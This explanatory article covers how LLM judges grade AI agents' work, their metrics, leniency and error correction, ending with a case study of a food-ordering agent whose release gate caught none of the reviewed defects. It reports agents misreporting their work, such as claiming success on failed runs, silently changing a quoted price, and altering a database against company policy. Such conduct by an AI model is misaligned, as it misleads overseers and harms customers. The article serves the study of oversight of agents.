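# Grading open-ended findings by AI agents: single language-model judges, annotated reference lists and panels of judges

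## How open-ended claims are graded and how a grader's errors are counted

Grading open-ended work means scoring answers that can be right in many wordings. AI agents now produce this kind of work. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task in many steps, such as running code or searching files. A company can give an agent a table of sales or a folder of logs and get back a written analysis. Each claim in that analysis is a finding, and a grader has to decide which findings are true and whether the agent missed anything important. Human experts are the most trusted graders, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use another LLM, called an LLM judge.

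Suppose an agent receives a table with a year of IT support incidents and writes five findings:

- Printer faults account for most hardware incidents.
- Incidents take longer to resolve as the year goes on.
- Hardware is the most common category of incident.
- Network incidents doubled between spring and autumn.
- Few incidents arrive at weekends.

The table resembles those in *InsightBench* (Sahu, Puri and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or standard test set, built from 100 business datasets. The researchers planted patterns in the data for agents to discover. In one incident table, they made resolution times grow steadily with the date and worded the planted finding as "Time to resolution increases linearly over time." The agent above found this pattern, but its sentence shares only the word "to" with theirs.

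A program that looks for an exact match would therefore mark the finding wrong. ROUGE, an older metric that counts shared words, would give the agent's sentence a score of almost zero and give a high score to "Time to resolution decreases linearly over time", which is false. Sahu and colleagues rejected such metrics as a poor match for human preferences and used an LLM to compare the meanings instead.

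Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice of grading with a language model "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Such a judge was cheap to run at scale and could explain its scores. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found LLM judging in under 1% of papers on text generation before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human evaluation.

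### Ways of grading

In the simplest setup, one judge model sees one output and gives it a score, or a pass or fail. The grading is reference-free if the judge has no list of correct findings to compare the output with. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found single-output scoring in 42 of the 49 studies they reviewed. The cost of this method grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. But absolute scores are likely to shift when developers replace the judge model, as Zheng and colleagues warned.

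A judge can also read two outputs and pick the better one. This suits matters of taste, where people find comparing easier than scoring. Comparing every pair takes many judgments, 45 per task for ten agents and 190 for twenty. The verdict is also only relative, so if two analyses of the incident table both contain a false claim about network incidents, the judge still picks one of them as better.

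Many developers give the judge a rubric, a written set of criteria with the points each one earns. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up a judge that scores single outputs, using five LLMs and four benchmarks that experts had graded. Giving the judge one whole rubric worked best, cutting the scoring error by 9 to 25 percentage points. More elaborate setups, such as splitting the criteria into separate questions or having software optimise the prompt, did worse. In several cases the single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

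To grade findings against a reference list, an expert first writes down the findings that a good analysis should contain. A matcher, usually also an LLM, then decides whether each of the agent's findings means the same as an entry on the list. This should be easier than working out from a table whether a claim is true, and there is some evidence that it is. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, twice each with the order of the answers swapped. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when they had it solve each problem on its own first and put that solution into the grading prompt. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also reports that LLMs grade free-form answers more accurately with a reference answer than without one. But these tests used questions with a known answer, whereas a list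 of findings can be incomplete. Even a matcher that makes no mistakes will then reject true claims that the list omits.

A panel has several judges grade the same output and combines their verdicts by a vote, an average or a veto, in which a few rejections are enough to fail the output. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) was an early proposal to build panels from different models. The benefit depends on the judges making different mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that a judge from the same model family as the system under test probably has the same knowledge gaps and will pass errors that neither model can recognise.

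Finally, a program can check some claims directly. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and a grader can check the database for the reservation instead of relying on the agent's message. In the incident table, a few lines of code could count network incidents by month and show that the claim that they doubled is false. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable. But they can fail valid answers that take an unexpected form, and someone must first turn each sentence into a calculation, for example by deciding how many weekend incidents count as "few".

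Developers combine these methods. For example, a panel can use a rubric, or a program can check the numbers in a report while an LLM matches the other claims to a reference list.

### Scoring the agent

A grader with a reference list can summarise the agent's work in three figures. Suppose the expert's list for the incident table has four entries. The agent's findings about printers, resolution times and hardware match three of them. The agent missed the fourth, that one technician handles far more incidents than any colleague.

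Recall is the share of the reference list that the agent's findings cover, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of the agent's findings that match the list, here 3 of 5, or 60%. The network claim and the weekend claim both lower precision. The weekend claim is true, but it counts against the agent because the expert did not list it.

F1 combines the two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

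For this agent, F1 is about 67%. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An agent that wrote 200 claims and matched all four entries would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. The ordinary average would be 51%, while F1 would be about 4%. Sahu and colleagues had scored individual findings by coverage alone, so false findings did not lower an agent's score. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) added precision and F1 for that reason, using graded match scores instead of a yes or no.

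### Scoring the judge

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting correct work or accepting wrong work, and a separate rate measures how often it avoids each. The approval rate for correct work is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Papers often call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate, or sensitivity and specificity. A judge is lenient if it tends to accept both correct and wrong outputs.

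Below, "recall" always means an agent's coverage of a reference list, so an agent with low recall has left things out of its analysis. Some papers use the word for judges instead. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) uses it for the share of real defects that a judge catches, so low recall there means that the judge let errors through. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls the two judge rates "positive recall" and "negative recall".

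Now take 100 outputs, of which 92 are right and 8 are wrong. A judge accepts 96% of the right ones and rejects 25% of the wrong ones. These figures are close to what Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured when fourteen models judged feedback on students' code. On average the verdicts fall out like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 88.3 | 3.7 | 92 |
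| Wrong outputs | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 94.3 | 5.7 | 100 |

The judge passes 6 of the 8 wrong outputs, yet its raw agreement with the truth is about 90%, because it grades 88.3 right outputs and 2 wrong ones correctly. It marks 94.3% of the outputs as correct, which also looks good because the true figure is 92%.

Raw agreement doesn't show this because 92% of the outputs in the sample are correct. Even if the judge caught every error, its agreement would rise by only 6 points. A judge that accepted everything without reading it would agree with the truth 92% of the time, a higher rate than this judge's.

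The reported score is close to the truth partly by luck. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation:

reported score = true accuracy × approval rate + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − error detection rate)

In the example, the judge accepts six wrong outputs and rejects 3.7 correct ones, so its errors partly offset each other. For this judge, they cancel out when about 95% of outputs are correct. Below that level, the judge overstates the agent's accuracy, and the overstatement grows as the agent gets worse. If only half the outputs were correct, the judge would still score the agent at 85.5%.

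### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two judge rates. Here it is (96% + 25%) / 2, or 60.5%, where blind acceptance of everything scores 50%. Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, carries the same information on another scale:

J = approval rate + error detection rate − 1

The judge in the example has a J of 0.21. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses or accepts everything scores 0. Neither measure depends on how many of the outputs are wrong.

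Collot and colleagues show that when someone uses a judge to compare two systems, J is the share of the true difference that remains in the judged scores. Suppose one agent is right 92% of the time and another 82%. The example judge would score them at 94.3% and 92.2%, shrinking a ten-point gap to about two. In their simulation of 100,000 judge selections, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking systems in 75% of cases, against 67.5% when choosing by ordinary accuracy. They drew the simulated judges' error rates evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1. Real judges' error rates surely don't span that range, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

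F1 is a poor way to evaluate a judge, although many papers report it. The example judge's verdicts give an F1 of about 95% if "correct" is the class of interest, but about 29% if "wrong" is.

Chance-corrected agreement is a better measure than raw agreement. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement two graders would reach by luck, given how often each uses each label. In the example, raw agreement is 90% but kappa is only about 0.24. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared the two figures for 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' study, and found gaps of 34 to 41 percentage points. An agreement of 85% there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same inflation of raw agreement among judges that label nearly everything "safe". Collot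 and colleagues rightly object that kappa still depends on the share of wrong outputs in the sample. If only 1 output in 100 were wrong, the example judge's kappa would fall to about 0.08 while its J stayed at 0.21.

One published measure of leniency has a similar weakness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes that are false acceptances. The example judge's leniency is 62% on these 100 outputs, but the same judge's leniency would be 95% on a sample in which half the outputs were wrong.

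Balanced accuracy and J do not show whether a judge errs towards accepting or rejecting, so readers also need the two rates behind them. A harsh judge that accepted 25% of right outputs and rejected 96% of wrong ones would also have a balanced accuracy of 60.5%. Erring towards acceptance seems to be common, and not only in code feedback. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers, and found that they accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones.

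Someone who knows both rates can also run Lee and colleagues' relation backwards and correct the reported score:

true accuracy = (reported score + error detection rate − 1) / J

With the example's figures, this gives 0.193 / 0.21, or 92%. But dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the reported score nearly five times larger. If the judge had accepted 92 outputs instead of 94.3, which could easily happen by chance in a batch of 100, the corrected accuracy would be 81%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, adds that a judge's rates can differ from one system to the next. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

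The rates have to be estimated from outputs that people have labelled by hand, and few of those outputs are wrong. A person who labels 100 outputs like those in the example finds about 8 errors. If the judge catches 2 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its error detection rate runs from 7% to 59%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, with about ten correct and ten wrong outputs, and then adding more of whichever kind would narrow the final estimate most. But when 8% of outputs are wrong, a person has to read about 625 of them to collect 50 errors.

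## Fourteen models judging feedback on students' code

Jain and colleagues used 366 faulty programs that high-school students had written for 69 Python exercises. Fourteen language models each corrected every program and wrote comments on particular lines to help the student. The same 14 models then judged all the comments, including their own. Human experts had also read all the comments from six of the models, almost 6,000 in total, and marked 453 as invalid. The labels for GPT-4's comments came with the original set of programs. Labelling the comments from the other five models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5) took about 200 hours.

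Comments counted as valid even if they only suggested ways to improve the code's quality (755 comments) or gave information the student didn't need (145). Of the invalid comments, 362 made wrong suggestions and 91 referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus. Jain and colleagues call this share the writer's precision, although they had no reference list to match the comments against.

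The judges had no such list either. Each one saw the exercise, the student's program, the test results, the writer's corrected program and the writer's comments, which the prompt presented as a teaching assistant's work. It had to list the student's mistakes, look at how the corrected program dealt with them, and label each comment as valid or invalid with a short reason. One weakness is that the same model wrote the corrected program and the comments. If that model misunderstood the student's mistake, its fix and its comment will probably agree, and the comment will look right.

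### How lenient the judges were

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Of the 14 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). In a batch of 100 comments, 8 of them invalid, it would reject about four of the invalid comments and 15 of the valid ones.

Part of that strictness may come from the generous labels. A judge that rejected every code-quality suggestion and every unneeded explanation would accept 83.7% of the valid comments, almost exactly Gemini's figure, though this could be a coincidence.

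A model's popularity was not a reliable guide to how well it detected errors. Jain and colleagues compared each model's error detection with its Elo rating, a score that the Chatbot Arena website computes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Some highly rated models caught few errors. People who vote for the more pleasing answer are probably not testing whether the model can spot a wrong diagnosis of someone else's bug.

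Developers and researchers rely on single judges like these. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) used GPT-4.1, one of the same 14 judges, to grade 442 pieces of feedback. It labelled 92.5% of them helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. A judge that catches one error in four and raises no false alarms would label 2% incorrect when the real figure is 8%. The researchers also had a model write test cases to expose the students' bugs, and ran them to check them. Only 66% worked, and 24% failed even on the correct reference program. The 2.0% figure deserves much less trust than the 24%, which came from running the tests, but the gap between them doesn't measure GPT-4.1's leniency, because a working test case is harder to write than a helpful remark.

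### Majority votes and vetoes

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate the share of a new model's comments that were valid, without labelling its output. They compared methods by their largest error on the six labelled writers.

The worst estimate from a single judge was 17.6 points too low. It was for Qwen Coder Plus, whose true share was 92.8%, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. Leniency cannot produce an error that large on these writers, because even a judge that accepted everything would overstate the share for GPT-4, the writer with the lowest true share, by only 13.5 points.

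The usual remedy is a majority vote, in which a comment passed if at least 8 of the 14 judges accepted it. This reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points, again too large to be an overestimate. Much of this error came from missing verdicts. In 9.7% of cases, the software could not match a verdict to a comment because the judge had misquoted the comment, given the wrong line number or invented a label such as "partially valid". Because a comment needed eight acceptances, every missing verdict counted as a rejection. The researchers then standardised the labels and line numbers and matched misquoted comments by approximate wording, which cut the missing verdicts to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points.

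The paper's own rule was a minority veto, in which a comment fails if at least four judges reject it. A missing verdict does not count as a rejection, so gaps in the data matter less. On the repaired data, the largest error was 2.8 points.

The veto rejected only 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Applied to the 100 outputs from the earlier example, of which 8 are wrong, it would miss 5.5 wrong outputs and reject 4.1 correct ones. It would report that 93.4% are correct, close to the true 92%, mainly because the two kinds of mistake offset each other. The veto is therefore adequate for estimating the overall percentage but of little use for finding which comments are wrong. The paper gives both 26% and 29% as the share of invalid comments that none of the 14 judges rejected, and no vote among these judges could catch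 those comments.

The threshold of four also depends on human labels. All 14 judges correctly accepted only 58% of the valid comments, so a veto by any single judge could reject up to 42% of them. If the rule required ten rejections, nearly everything would pass. False rejections and false acceptances balance at some threshold in between, but a developer can't find it without knowing which comments are valid. It also shifts with the share of wrong outputs. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they needed labelled data to choose four. They report a largest error of 4.4 points on the unrepaired data, with the veto tested on held-out writers.

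These errors look small partly because the six writers' rates were so similar. Guessing 91% for every writer, without reading any comments, would be off by at most 4.5 points. The majority vote's largest error was slightly higher than that, even after the repairs.

### Correcting a lenient judge's score

Another approach is to correct the total for the judge's errors afterwards, using the formula from the previous section. To derive it, let g be the true share of correct outputs and p the share that the judge passes. TPR is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and TNR is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects.

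The outputs that pass come from two groups. The judge passes a fraction TPR of the correct outputs and a fraction 1 − TNR of the wrong ones, so

p = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

Multiplying this out and collecting the terms that contain g gives

p = (1 − TNR) + g × (TPR + TNR − 1)

The term 1 − TNR is the pass rate that the judge would give an agent that was always wrong. The expression that multiplies g is Youden's J. Subtracting 1 − TNR from both sides and dividing by J leaves

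g = (p − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correction Lee and colleagues proposed for LLM judges is the same formula.

In the 100-output example, the formula recovers the true share of 92%, but it magnifies chance errors almost fivefold because J is only 0.21. If chance adds one percentage point to the pass rate, the corrected share rises to 97%.

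Judging more outputs reduces the margin of error slowly. With 100 outputs, the 95% margin of error on this pass rate is about 4.5 points either way, so the corrected share has a margin of about 22 points. With 1,000 outputs, the corrected share still has a margin of about 7 points, even if the developer knows both of the judge's rates exactly.

Errors in those rates also affect the corrected share. In the example, a one-point error in the approval rate moves it by more than four points, while a one-point error in the error detection rate moves it by less than half a point. The approval rate has the larger effect because it applies to the correct outputs, which make up 92 of the 100. This is easy to miss because the correction is needed due to the low error detection rate.

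The formula can also give impossible results. If the example judge passed 97 of the 100 outputs, the corrected share would be 105%. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct its scores, not just report the rate. But if a judge never reports a defect, J is 0 and the formula is undefined.

The correction is much safer with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 87.1% of the similar ones and 96.8% of the others, which gives a J of 0.84. At that J, the correction turns a one-point error in the raw figure into an error of only 1.2 points, and the researchers could apply it to 65,704 pairs.

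### Fitting all the judges at once

Jain and colleagues applied the pass-rate formula to every combination of the 14 writers and 14 judges. This gave them 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns, which were the true share for each writer and two rates for each judge. They used an optimisation program to search for the values that best reproduced the observed pass rates.

A high pass rate can mean that the writer is good or that the judge is lenient, and the pass rates alone can't separate the two, even with 196 observations for 42 unknowns. Without any human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points.

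The researchers therefore added a penalty for solutions that departed from the human labels. They gave the heaviest weight to the judges' error detection rates, because that setting worked best. The method matched the best vote with labels for one writer, and its error fell to 1.2 points with labels for five. To evaluate a new model, a developer has all 14 judges grade its comments, adds the 14 new pass rates to the table and runs the fit again.

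The regression's error of 1.2 points is an average, whereas the veto's 2.8 is its worst error on any of the six writers. When the regression uses five labelled writers, only one is left to test it on, and the 1.2 is the error on that writer averaged over the six ways of choosing it. Predicting each writer's share from the average of the other five, with no judges, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that, which is a real gain but much smaller than the drop from 17.6 to 1.2. The labels also take about 40 hours of expert work per writer.

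### Whether a judge's rates hold for other writers

Correcting one writer's score with a judge's rates measured on other writers assumes that those rates stay the same. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and accept that error detection could depend on the kind of mistake or the model that made it. Their test somewhat supports the assumption, since the rates from five writers predicted the sixth well, but most of those six had nearly the same share of valid comments.

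Judges will probably have more trouble catching errors by a stronger writer. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), judges of different strengths graded solutions by writers of different strengths. As the writers improved, the judges' approval rate for correct solutions approached 100%, but the writers' errors became harder to detect. Weak writers contradicted themselves, which judges noticed, whereas strong writers tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

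Both changes push the corrected score up, and even small ones can make it useless. Suppose a developer measures the example judge's rates on an old model and then uses them to correct a new model's score. On the new model's work, the judge accepts 98% of correct outputs instead of 96%, and rejects 15% of wrong ones instead of 25%. If 92% of the new model's outputs are correct, the judge passes 97% of them and the correction returns 105%.

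*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested how judges' accuracy depends on which model writes the flawed answers. The researchers took 200 questions, each with a correct and a flawed answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite GPT-4o's flawed answers. The questions, correct answers and types of error stayed the same, and GPT-4o rated the two sets of flaws as equally subtle. All seven judges did worse on Claude's versions, by 17.8 points on average and by up to 40 points on one kind of factual error. The judges' ranking stayed mostly the same, so a developer could use one set of labelled errors to choose a judge, but shouldn't expect the measured rates to hold for errors written by another model. These judges compared two answers instead of passing or failing one, so the size of the drop may differ for the judges in Jain and colleagues' study.

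Fiedler's biology test shows how badly a shared correction can go wrong. The writers were two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. When the rates were measured separately for each writer, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

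The shared correction failed on maths questions even though the judge's rates did not differ clearly between the two writers. It put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the writers were almost exactly equal.

Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++. It takes the share of correct answers in a labelled sample of the writer's own work and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, which get less weight if the judge is poor. In biology it picked the right winner, though it put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. In maths its interval included the true difference. But PPI++ needs a new labelled sample for each writer, which is the work a shared correction is supposed to save.

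### Judges from 2026

All the judges Jain and colleagues used date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models catch far more errors on the tasks where researchers have tested them, but most are still biased towards accepting work, especially when its errors are hard to see.

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they tested old and new judges on the same 1,019 runs by agents that operate computers. Human annotators had labelled every run as a success or a failure. The researchers also picked out 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed at first.

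| Judge | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures rejected, all runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures rejected, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |

GPT-4o was also one of the 14 judges of code feedback. No judge in that study rejected more than 53.5% of the invalid comments, while GPT-4o rejected 69% of the failed runs in this one. The age of the models therefore explains only part of the difference between the two studies, and the task explains some of it. In the table, Claude Opus 4.8 caught about four times as many of the hard failures as GPT-4o did, but it also rejected 30% of the hard successes. The best judges have become more balanced on these runs, but they are still not reliable.

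Across all 27 judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and among the strongest judges by about two to one. Sun and colleagues traced this to the agent's account of its work. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success therefore tends to pass. Something similar may have happened with the code feedback, where judges saw each comment beside a fix by the same model. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason longer brought only small gains.

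Other tests mostly show the same lean towards acceptance. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. It accepted 310 of 336 good ones (92%) and rejected 142 of 191 bad ones (74%). *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews studies of models that check answers during training and also finds a lean towards acceptance. On one set of maths problems, an LLM produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections. Some models lean towards rejection instead, such as a specialised maths model that wrongly accepted only 2% of incorrect answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

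*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) describes the evidence for computer code as still mixed. It cites a test in which a judge had to detect deliberately harmful security patches and averaged only 55.4% accuracy.

Judges do best on narrow questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 judges a research report or the record of a coding task, and asked whether the work met one specific requirement. The best balanced accuracy was 94.7% for the reports and 89.4% for the coding tasks. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The researchers had removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to check, which a developer grading open-ended findings can't always do.

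*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* reports an even higher accuracy, 96.5% on average for ten recent models, but these judges were given the correct answer. In 553 of the 600 cases, the researchers also took the judges' own verdict as the truth, because at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it. If nearly every judge missed an error, their verdict would therefore count as correct. Switching models still changed the share of mistakes that were false acceptances by up to 56 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered that share by 29 points. Lower reasoning effort made no difference.

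The lean toward accepting work can reverse when a model writes a program to do the checking. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write checking programs for the work of AI agents. Every model's programs were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting valid ones. They rejected 79% to 96% of the bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. The programs explicitly failed most of the valid solutions they did not pass, rather than leaving them undecided. GPT-6 Astra ranked first.

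## An automated judge on a food-ordering agent

The studies above took each verdict directly from the judge. In a working product, the verdict also has to reach the process that decides whether a new version is ready for release, and it can be lost before it gets there. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem at Lumivate, whose agent takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart and answers questions about products. It should place an order only after the customer has explicitly confirmed it.

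The agent is in live use, but a program generated the conversations in the study. They were in English and Mandarin, for a coffee brand in Singapore, and covered 34 kinds of scenario, such as group orders and cancellations. Most had five to nine customer messages. The paper calls each conversation a round.

After each round, an LLM judge passed or failed the agent on three criteria: intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate program, the release gate, passed or failed the round as a whole. Human reviewers looked for what the gate had missed by reading the full transcripts and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it sends to the menu, cart and order software.

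### What the gate caught

In one batch of 31 rounds, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two of them (22%). With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 rounds, the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects and the gate caught none (0%, with an interval of 0% to 14%). The first rate is a share of problem types and the second is a share of individual defects, so they are not directly comparable.

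The 22% and 0% figures are also hard to reconcile, because the 31 rounds are the first 31 of the 100, and the gate failed none of the 100. The most likely explanation is that the two catches came from a log where the system automatically saves cases that the judge failed on one of its criteria. If so, the 22% is based on the judge's scores and the 0% on the gate's decisions.

The human review has weaknesses too. A single analyst found the 23 defects and probably missed others. When two annotators independently labelled another sample of 80 rounds, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

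The program also generated more of the difficult scenarios than real customers would. Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to do better on ordinary traffic, but the way the gate worked makes this unlikely.

### Where the faults got lost

A fault can go uncaught in a system like this because the judge doesn't notice it, the rubric has no category for it, or nothing acts on what the judge wrote. At Lumivate, nothing acted on the judge's notes. The gate didn't use the judge's scores either. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

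In a set of 220 rounds, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, but only because the agent had not responded. A flawless judge would not have changed either result. The paper's headline result, that the gate caught none of the 23 defects, therefore reflects the gate more than the model.

The rubric had gaps as well. Across all the batches, the reviewers confirmed 30 types of recurring problem, and half of them matched none of the judge's three criteria:

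| Kind of problem | Problem types | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart, quantities and earlier offers | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Intent, in part |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Guardrails, such as the confirmation step | 3 | None |
| Recovery, such as returning to normal after a customer drops a request for help | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

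Of the judge's 125 notes, 114 described a fault in the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice. Anyone who sorted the failures by criterion would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone, when the notes were about mishandled orders. The researchers sorted the notes by subject with a keyword search, which is a crude method, but that hardly matters when nearly all the notes were filed under the same criterion.

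New categories might not fix this. The judge also filed eight of the other 11 notes under brand voice, so it may simply have favoured that label. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of conversations in which one reply contained a planted flaw, and asked them to find the flaw and choose its type from a list of seven. The weaker judges tended to choose the same type repeatedly, even though the list included self-contradiction and forgotten instructions.

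Rubrics did better in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* by Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026). Their judge writes a rubric for each task before it sees the agent's work. It later checks separately for actions the user didn't request, such as buying a warranty along with a product. It wrongly passed only 1% to 8% of failed runs, while two older judges wrongly passed at least 22% and 45%. Those two judges, as published, also used older models. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the gain in agreement with human labels to the rubric design, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

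Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually detected the faults and that the rest of the system discarded its notes. But they did not check the notes against human labels round by round, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Between them, the two annotators found defects in 16 of the 80 rounds they labelled (20%), while the judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 rounds it reviewed. If the two sets of rounds are alike, most of the notes were false alarms.

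*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a companion paper on the same agent, describes a period when a fix to the confirmation step went too far. In about half of the rounds, the agent placed no order even though the customer had explicitly confirmed. The judge's notes about the confirmation step cover 105 of the 220 rounds, or 48%. If those rounds come from that period, many of the notes were right. Until someone checks whether they do, it would be risky to let the notes control the gate, which would then have failed more than half of the rounds.

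### Faults that lie between turns

Some faults are hard to notice because no single message contains them. In one round, the customer asks what a flat white costs in total, how much caffeine it contains and whether it is stronger than a latte, then writes "ok cool, just confirm my order". "My order" means the flat white from the first message, at the price the agent quoted then. Zhang and colleagues found that in conversations like this, the agent can lose track of the order or change the price without telling the customer.

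Suppose the agent quotes $6 in its first reply, then places the order at $7 and thanks the customer warmly. Both replies look fine on their own. To find the error, a judge has to identify which offer the customer accepted, go back three messages for the price, and compare it with the price in the tool call that placed the order. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply would miss it. Lumivate's judge reported no failure in this round.

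The same difficulty can affect safety. Another customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge has to compare the allergy with the drinks already in the cart.

Zhang and colleagues rate how often the judge catches different kinds of fault, from "medium" for an invented statistic to almost never for a lost order like the flat white. They give no counts for these ratings. The judge's many notes about the confirmation step also suggest that it noticed some faults that span several turns.

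*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) provides clearer evidence that judges overlook faults in transactions. Im ran customer-service agents through simulated airline and shop conversations, and two people labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11, the agent had changed the database against company policy, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. A GPT-4.1-mini judge, which read the messages and tool calls, passed all 11, even when Im added the policy to its prompt. Im used the judge's own pass-or-fail verdict, so a disconnected gate cannot explain the result.

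Without the policy, a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. With the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct.

A simple program caught all 11 and failed only 2 of those 55. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. Someone has to specify beforehand which tasks call for a change, and the program can't tell whether the change was correct. The annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent mishandled a change in any way, including leaving out a necessary one. The program caught 24 of these, while GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 without the policy.

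Lumivate could have used a similar check for the rule that an explicit confirmation must lead to an order. Its program checks run in less than three seconds. But Zhang and colleagues admit in the companion paper that none of these checks tested that rule and that only human review caught the bug.

### A gate that flags nothing

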